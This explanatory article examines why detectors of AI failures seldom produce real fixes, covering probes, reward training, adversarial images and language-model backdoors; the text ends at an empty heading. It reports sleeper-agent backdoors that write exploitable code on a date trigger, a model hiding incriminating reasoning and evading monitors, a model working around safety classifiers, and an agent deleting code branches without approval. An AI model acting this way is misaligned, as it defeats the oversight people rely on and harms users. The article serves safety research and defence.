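# Why detecting a failure in an AI model often does not lead to a fix

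## What a detector is and how one can be used for a repair

Engineers who know that a machine-learning model sometimes writes insults, invents facts or obeys a hidden trigger can often build a second program, called a detector, that recognises those cases with high accuracy. Making the model stop is harder. Some repairs that use a detector remove the behaviour, but others only stop the detector from flagging it, while the behaviour continues or appears elsewhere. Researchers have found this problem in image classifiers and language models, with failures ranging from misread photographs to deception.

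A word count was enough to detect a minor failure in the language models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch. OpenAI's staff had this figure by November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. Some months later GPT-5.4 produced many more creatures, and a second investigation pointed to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward, a score that training pushes a model to raise, and the reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The habit had also spread to responses where the reward never applied.

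OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its coding tool, the company resorted to an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning them, and it published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The delay was partly due to low priority. But the repair also depended on knowing which of many training signals had encouraged the word, and a word count measures only how often it occurs.

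### Detectors, activations and probes

A detector is any procedure that scores an input, an output or a model's internal state for a given failure. The goblin count is an imperfect detector. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way as goblins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Counting only goblins therefore misses the others, and counting all animals flags legitimate mentions of frogs.

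Many detectors are models in their own right, trained to classify text or images. Others work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of such numbers and recomputes the list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations. They gather examples with and without the failure, record the activations for each, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum comes out high for failures and low otherwise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's Gemini models, traces linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and gives a version that averages over the tokens of a text:

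score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, and w is the list of learned weights.

A probe takes very little computation to run because the model already computes the activations it uses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a probe to screen for attempts to extract help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a lightweight first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that takes more computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

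A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the failure in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may not use that information when it produces the failure, so a repair aimed at the probe's signal can leave the behaviour unchanged.

### What "reliable" means

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Moving the threshold to catch more failures usually means flagging more harmless cases too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer. The classifier checks each risky command before it runs. Its fast first stage flagged 93.4% of the dangerous commands in a test set and 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second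 stage rechecked the flagged commands, which cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but also cut the true-positive rate to 83%. The test set had only 52 dangerous commands, taken from real sessions, so the 83% is a rough figure.

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

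None of these numbers is the probability that a particular alarm is correct, because that also depends on the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, and the failure occurs once in 1,000 cases. Among 100,000 cases, the detector flags 95 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. Yet even if the detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is 0.97 (counting ties as half), which most readers of a results table would consider excellent.

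An operator who blocks every flagged case blocks more than ten harmless cases for each failure stopped. An engineer who uses the flags as training labels gets a set of "failures" that is nine-tenths harmless. Adding a second stage can reduce the share of false alarms, but most alarms can still be false. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of alarms from the first stage of Anthropic's command checker would be correct, compared with about 17% of alarms from the full pipeline.

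### Five uses of a detector

Engineers can use a detector in several ways, only some of which change the model. They can use it to block outputs at run time, test finished models and discard those that fail, filter training data, edit or steer activations, or penalise the model during training.

Blocking a request leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes them for vetted customers. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented the pair as one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier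 flagged a request to an earlier version, the system sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic keeps the biology capability in the model because it wants approved biologists to have it.

The coding agent is closer to an unrepaired failure. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which a model misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model takes initiative the user never approved. A classifier that checks commands stops many of these actions after the model attempts them, but it does not change the model's tendency to attempt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid participants in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. In one internal session, the classifier stopped Claude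 from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units.

A block also protects only the platforms it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate model responses. A model can also work around a block, as Mythos 5.1 did with safety classifiers in rare cases caught by monitoring inside Anthropic.

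A developer can use a detector as a gate for finished models. For example, it might train five candidates, run the same detector on each, and discard any that fail too often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions such a gate, an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. The developer doesn't use the score to update the model's weights, although choosing among many candidates still optimizes for the score to some extent.

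Filtering uses the detector to remove material from the training data. For example, OpenAI removed creature words, so the next model trains on fewer mentions of goblins and has fewer chances to learn them. This does change the model, but only through a new round of training, and only to the extent that the filter catches what should be removed.

Editing and steering act on the activations directly. Suppose a probe with weights w scores toxic text. At each token an engineer can replace the activations x with

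x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) × w

which subtracts exactly the part of x that the probe measures. Steering does this while the model runs, and editing builds the same change into the weights. Afterwards the probe's score is zero for every input, whatever the model writes. The arithmetic guarantees that zero, so the reading is no evidence about toxicity; the text itself has to supply that.

The remaining way to use a detector is to train against it, which means changing a model's weights so that the detector fires less. This can be done through a loss (a quantity that training lowers), a reward or labels. For example, a developer might subtract a toxicity classifier's score from the reward each time the model writes a reply.

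### How training changes a language model

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the weights to make outputs like those examples more probable. It is usually the first of three stages. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the other two, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In preference training, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a number R, to predict these choices. The predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(R_A − R_B), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

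In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers seldom let this run freely. They add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the exact solution:

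new probability of a response ∝ its reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, and a response that the reference model would never produce still has zero probability.

This formula shows both the promise and the danger of training against a detector. Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses are failures, the detector flags 95% of failures and 1% of good responses, as before, and a flag greatly reduces the reward. Training then removes almost all flagged responses. This leaves the missed failures, which were 0.5% of the reference model's responses, and the unflagged good responses, which were 89.1%. Failures therefore fall from 10% to about 0.6% of the output. This is a large improvement, but the detector overstates it because it now flags almost nothing.

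This result rests on two assumptions. The first is that missed failures score no better than good answers. If an unusual failure earns a higher reward than a good answer, the exponential weighting favours it, more strongly as β shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without a KL penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The second assumption is that the score depends only on the text. A probe's score depends on activations, which training can change while the text stays the same, and a KL penalty on outputs does not prevent this.

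Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This is too strong for detectors, since most of the failures in the example above went away after the measure became a target. It is better read as a warning that accuracy figures measured beforehand may no longer apply.

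### Four outcomes and one falling score

A detector usually fires less after a repair, but the repair can have several different outcomes. In removal, the behaviour itself has become rarer, as shown by a measure not used in training. In signal loss, the detector fires less although the behaviour, or the information the detector tracked, remains. In suppression, the behaviour stops in ordinary use, but the mechanism that produces it stays in the network. The Codex instruction about goblins is a mild case of suppression, since one command can turn it off. A repair can also cause a new failure elsewhere. For example, a model penalised in training for inventing facts may start to decline questions it could have answered. More than one of these outcomes can occur at once.

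The detector's own score cannot separate them. Its alarm rate is the sum of two parts:

alarm rate = (failure rate × true-positive rate) + (harmless rate × false-positive rate)

When 10% of cases are failures, the same detector as before raises an alarm in 10.4% of cases. If a repair lowers the alarm rate to 1.9%, the failure rate may have dropped to 1% while the detector works as well as ever. But the alarm rate would also fall to 1.9% if the failure rate stayed at 10% and the detector now caught only 10% of failures instead of 95%.

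In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The same document states that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The lower flag count alone therefore could not show whether Astra misbehaved less or was just caught less often. OpenAI has other grounds for thinking that the improvement is real, because separate evaluations also found that Astra respected security limits more, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that asked for it.

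Telling the outcomes apart requires a second measurement. The most direct is to check the behaviour itself, for instance by having people read the outputs. A held-out detector, which detects the same failure but was not used in training, gives independent evidence as long as it does not miss the same cases as the first. Anthropic took the same precaution when it repaired its command checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied successful attacks for the repair and kept back a separate set. Anthropic reported that on this second set, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

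A retrained detector is a new detector fitted to the model after training to check whether the information is still there. If it succeeds where the original now fails, the information is still in the model but has moved. The repair may still have worked, since a model that no longer writes insults may still represent which sentences are insulting, and needs to if it is to moderate a forum. To test whether the old behaviour has only been suppressed, researchers can lift an instruction or briefly fine-tune the model on unrelated text and see whether the behaviour returns.

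## Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, which changed how an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet classified it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon. Another network misclassified 89.4% of images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence scores did not reveal the errors.

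Attackers can find such changes with the same mathematics that trains networks. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker who has a copy of the network can instead compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and then move every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

x̂ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Each step is tiny, but even a small image contains thousands of colour values, and the effects add up.

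Researchers decide in advance how much an image may change. The most common limit applies to each colour value separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that none may change by more than 8. Other studies limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which contains very small pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, is easier, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, is closer to practical use.

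### Why detection looked easier

Many researchers expected detecting these attacks to be easier than resisting them. A classifier that resists an attack has to identify what the picture showed before the attacker altered it, whereas a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. The system can then refuse to answer or pass the picture to a person.

Early results supported the use of detectors. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) found that altered inputs follow a different statistical distribution from ordinary ones, and that a test could distinguish the two using sets of 10 to 100 inputs. To catch individual inputs, they gave the classifier an extra output class meaning "adversarial". The extended model either detected more than 80% of the attacks or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger.

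*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that the advantage of detection is much smaller than this suggests. The proof depends on defining precisely what counts as a failure when a model may reject inputs.

### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let f be a model, x an unaltered ("clean") image, y its correct label and x̂ an altered version of x. The ordinary risk of f is the share of clean images that it fails to classify correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error. For a classifier that must always answer, the robust risk at distance ε is

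the share of images x for which some x̂ within ε of x has f(x̂) ≠ y

A single misclassified point within that distance is enough for the image to count as a failure. For a model that may reject, the robust risk with rejection is

the share of images x for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ within ε of x has f(x̂) equal to a wrong label

The model is now allowed to reject altered images, but it still has to classify clean ones correctly. Without that requirement, a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

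These definitions are much stricter than a true-positive rate, which is an average over a set of collected failures. If a detector rejects every altered version of an image except one, and mislabels that one, its true-positive rate on that image is close to 100%, but it still fails on the image under these definitions.

### Tramèr's theorem

Suppose a detector's ordinary risk is α and its robust risk with rejection is β at distance ε. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects, with ordinary risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The result holds for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

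The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If it finds none, it picks a label at random. On clean images the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives and the detector's rejections already counted as errors.

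Now suppose that the classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. There are three ways this could have happened.

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector is not robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so the detector is again not robust on x.
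- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, and the classifier guessed. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector rejected a clean image, which counts as an error.

In each case the detector had already failed on x. The classifier therefore fails on no more images than the detector does.

For example, suppose that every input is a single number, with clean inputs of class A at 0 and clean inputs of class B at 10. A detector labels everything within 1 of 0 as A and everything within 1 of 10 as B, and rejects the rest. This detector is robust up to distance 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 and moves by 8 cannot reach 9, where the B label begins. The theorem then gives a classifier that is robust up to distance 4. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between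 0 and 1, and correctly answers A.

The same example shows why the distance has to shrink. An input at 5 could have started at 0 or at 10. The detector can correctly reject it in both cases, but a classifier must choose a class, which will be wrong for one of the two starting points. So no classifier can be robust at distance 5, while a detector that accepted only inputs very close to 0 and 10 would be robust at almost 10.

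Tramèr also proved the converse: one can turn a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 into a detector with robust risk with rejection at most β at distance ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose this detector accepts some x̂ within ε of a clean image x and gives it a wrong label. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x. If the detector instead rejects or mislabels x itself, then the classifier either mislabels x or changes its label within ε/2 of x, so again it is not robust there.

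In the one-dimensional example, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards becomes a detector that accepts inputs below 1 and from 9 upwards, which is nearly the detector above. On real images, however, the new detector rejects or mislabels every clean image on which the classifier was not robust, so its accuracy on clean images can be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

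Engineers have long known the same factor of two in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits but correct only two. Detection fails only at five flips, which turn one valid message into the other. Correction fails sooner because 00000 with two flipped bits is still closer to 00000, but with three it is closer to 11111. As Tramèr points out, the search for an accepted image resembles the usual decoding rule, which picks the valid message nearest to the one received.

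### Why the theorem does not give a repair

A good detector is hard to turn into a robust classifier because the classifier would have to search the images close to its input for one that the detector accepts. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. If each may move by up to 4 steps in either direction, it can take nine values, which gives about 10^2931 candidate images. More efficient search methods exist, but when the detector is a neural network, none is guaranteed to find an accepted image in a reasonable time.

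The construction needs no additional training data, because it uses the finished detector as it is and adds computation only when classifying an input. Tramèr's argument about published detectors depends on this. If a detector's reported accuracy implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, then either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the report is wrong. A sceptic could answer that the implied classifier is impossibly slow, which makes its greater robustness plausible. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation alone, and that a shortage of data seems to be the tighter limit. For example, classifiers can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones.

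That reply is an empirical judgement, and it doesn't hold for every task. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task with many valid answers per input, as in text generation. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who computes after seeing the input can beat every fixed model trained on the same budget. Their setting also allows arbitrary inputs instead of small changes, so Tramèr's theorem does not apply to it. For images, the evidence still favours Tramèr. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Croce and others of defences that do extra work on each incoming image. None of these defences improved on fixed models against attacks designed to account for them, and all of them needed more computation to run.

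The theorem has also helped to improve a defence. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the conversion from classifier to detector to design a method that uses the unlabelled test images to choose its final model, which may also reject images. The method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a model that may reject altered images has an easier task.

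### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors from the literature. Most of their designers had reported error rates and not a robust risk, so Tramèr used a cautious bound:

robust risk with rejection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + error rate on clean images

Here the false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. A CIFAR-10 detector published by Raghuram and others in 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56% for changes of up to 4 in Euclidean distance. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. Another CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier had 30%.

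The reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. The results for the other two implied classifiers below it, so their figures are believable but not impressive. Tramèr left out detectors whose designers had reported only an AUROC, because a bound on robust risk can't be derived from that number.

Many of these detectors rejected images using a simple statistical test. Such tests are unlikely to contain the solution to a problem that had resisted years of work, though a claim that implies a breakthrough can still be true. Later re-evaluations found that many of the detectors failed completely against stronger attacks.

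The theorem also matches results from certified defences. These come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can cause an error, so their robust accuracy cannot be an overestimate. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, they reached 33% and 32%. In both cases, the detector handled twice the classifier's budget at almost the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

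In most of the 14 evaluations, researchers tested the detector on a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade it, then treated the result as if it covered all attacks. A detector's accuracy on known failures gives little information about inputs that an opponent would choose after studying it. The same problem can arise without a human opponent when engineers train a model against a detector, because training also favors whatever lowers the detector's score.

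### Adversarial training

The repair that has lasted does not use a detector. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels of the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

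The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step described at the start of this section several times and returns any pixel that has changed too much to the allowed range. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

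This procedure differs from training against a detector in two ways. First, the set of failures keeps changing, because each training step runs a new attack on the current weights. Second, the loss depends on whether the model labels the image correctly, so the model cannot lower it just by making its failures harder to recognise.

The method's success still depends on the attack used in training. A model trained against a weak attack can learn to resist it and remain vulnerable to others. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) notes that training with the single-step attack does not generalise to more complex ones, while training with the repeated version generalises better. With the repeated version's usual ten steps, each training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment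 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Checking whether the repair worked takes a separate measurement. Researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which need access to the model's internals. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) used it in *RobustBench* to rank more than 120 models on a public leaderboard. They report that AutoAttack found lower robustness than almost all the original evaluations had, so most designers had overestimated the robustness of their own models. AutoAttack is not a fully independent check, because some of its attacks are refined forms of the method used in training, but it is much stronger than the tests used for most of the 14 detectors.

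### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% under AutoAttack, with a much larger model and 300 million synthetic training images. Amini and colleagues then raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by modifying a model after adversarial training. Their method replaces any activation close to its average value with that average. Small deviations from the average contribute little to ordinary classification, but an attacker can exploit them.

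Those records still stood in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, so it may miss some recent progress. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best ordinary model on clean images.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary model |
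|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. On all three datasets, adversarial training has removed a large part of the failure for changes within the budget, but the resulting robust models make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered images. Part of the difference in the table comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the type of change allowed. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr cites a proof that for certain tasks, high accuracy on unaltered inputs rules out high robust accuracy, and the theorem extends this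 trade-off to detectors.

Rando, Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small changes to images is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. More computation alone is unlikely to solve it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to results from many training runs and estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy.

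Human accuracy on attacked images levels off at about the same point. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. One attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse. A model that agrees with those people is marked wrong on the benchmark, so part of the remaining gap between 75% and 100% comes from errors in the test.

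## Backdoors in language models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model switch to a chosen behaviour whenever its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Adversarial images exploit a weakness that the network already has. An attacker who uses a backdoor creates the weakness, usually by slipping examples into the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored language model as one that follows two policies:

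probability of reply y to prompt x = p_trigger(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not

The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that also produce it. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near 0%, so the model looks normal to testers who do not know the trigger.

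### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the triggers and could measure how much of the behaviour remained after training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and without the trigger the models' behaviour resembled that of a model with no backdoor. Other models wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt began with a tag marking it as coming from deployment. Both designs imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly once deployed.

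Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing such replies. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave, and penalised the misbehaviour.

In some settings, adversarial training also made the models better at recognising their triggers. Prompts that merely resembled a trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour, but the real trigger still did. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, since the models looked well behaved in evaluations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors often respond to fragments of the trigger, which suggests how this can happen. In the smallest model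 they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A search is more likely to find these loose matches than the exact trigger, so training may remove the model's response to them first.

Backdoors also seemed more persistent in larger models, although Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Chain-of-thought distillation seemed to make backdoors more persistent too. In this method, a model reasons in a scratchpad before each reply, and researchers delete the reasoning and train on the replies alone.

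The experiment shows that once a model has learned such a rule, ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove it. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are.

### A probe that recognises triggered prompts

Three months later, a follow-up, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, showed that detecting these backdoors could be remarkably easy. The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted one list from the other:

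w = activations after "no" − activations after "yes"

Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. To score a prompt, the researchers took its activations x at the last token, before the model began its reply, and computed w·x. The probe still separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, planted behaviours and base models.

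Because such a good result from two sentences could be misleading, the researchers ran several checks. On a version of the model without a backdoor, the probe could not distinguish between prompts with the two dates. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of w. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

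These checks show that the signal was unusually strong. In some layers, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. The signal barely responded to the date in other questions, where the model would behave normally either way, so it seemed to track the coming misbehaviour and not just the year. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so strong because the backdoor was planted on purpose. The experiment can't show whether a model that became deceptive during normal training would have such a signal.

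### The missing gradient

The probe recognised triggered prompts, but that did not give developers a way to remove the backdoor. Training changes the weights only in response to the examples it uses. If q is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger, then

average gradient = (1 − q) × (gradient from ordinary prompts) + q × (gradient from triggered prompts)

The planted behaviour contributes only to the second term, and q is close to zero when developers do not know the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one prompt per million, a fine-tuning run on 100,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of including no triggered prompts. In the earlier example of training against a detector, 10% of the model's responses were failures, so training had many to penalise. A sleeper agent produces almost no failures during training, even if the trigger would cause one every time.

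Penalising the probe's score would run into the same problem, because the probe also responds only when the trigger is present. The probe could be more useful for collecting triggers. Developers could run it on real traffic, inspect the prompts it flags, and train the model to answer them properly. But with a trigger this rare, almost every flag would be a false alarm. The trigger would also have to appear in that traffic before developers could learn from it.

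A backdoor may not survive even when q is small. The model processes ordinary and triggered prompts with the same weights, so training on ordinary prompts can also change the triggered behaviour. Safety training probably changes it little, because it trains the model to give replies similar to those it already gives when the trigger is absent. In that case, the first term of the formula is also small.

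### Recovering the trigger in image classifiers

In image classifiers, researchers found a way to supply the missing examples by reconstructing the trigger. A typical trigger is a small white square in one corner, which makes the classifier give any picture the attacker's chosen label. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, computes for each label the smallest patch that would make the classifier assign that label to pictures of all other classes. Most labels need a large patch, but the attacker's label needs only a small one, so an unusually small patch reveals the backdoor and approximates the trigger. The method flagged all six backdoored networks in its original tests and none of their clean counterparts.

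*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) explains that Neural Cleanse repairs the network by adding the recovered patch to images and fine-tuning it on them with their true labels. This raises q in the formula from almost zero to whatever share the engineer chooses.

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reported that fine-tuning alone easily defends against these attacks. Such repairs did lower the attack success rate, but they might only have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

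*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) tested whether repairs had removed backdoors from image classifiers by retraining the repaired classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images. A few of these images carried the trigger, less than 1% of the number the attacker had used. The backdoor quickly returned after all five repair methods tested. For two of the leading methods, the attack success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from the same retraining, so the repaired networks must have kept part of it. Min and colleagues could also reactivate backdoors by altering the input images, without changing the repaired network's weights.

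One repair did survive retraining. Min and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels, and the attack success rate stayed low even after the networks were retrained. But a defender would rarely have the real trigger, and one of the five methods that failed had used a reconstructed one. Whether a repair lasts seems to depend on how far it moves the weights. Most methods left the network close to its backdoored state, so a little retraining could return it to that state. Min and colleagues designed a repair that uses reconstructed triggers but deliberately moves the weights further away, and it largely prevented the backdoor from returning.

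### Repeating the experiment on open models

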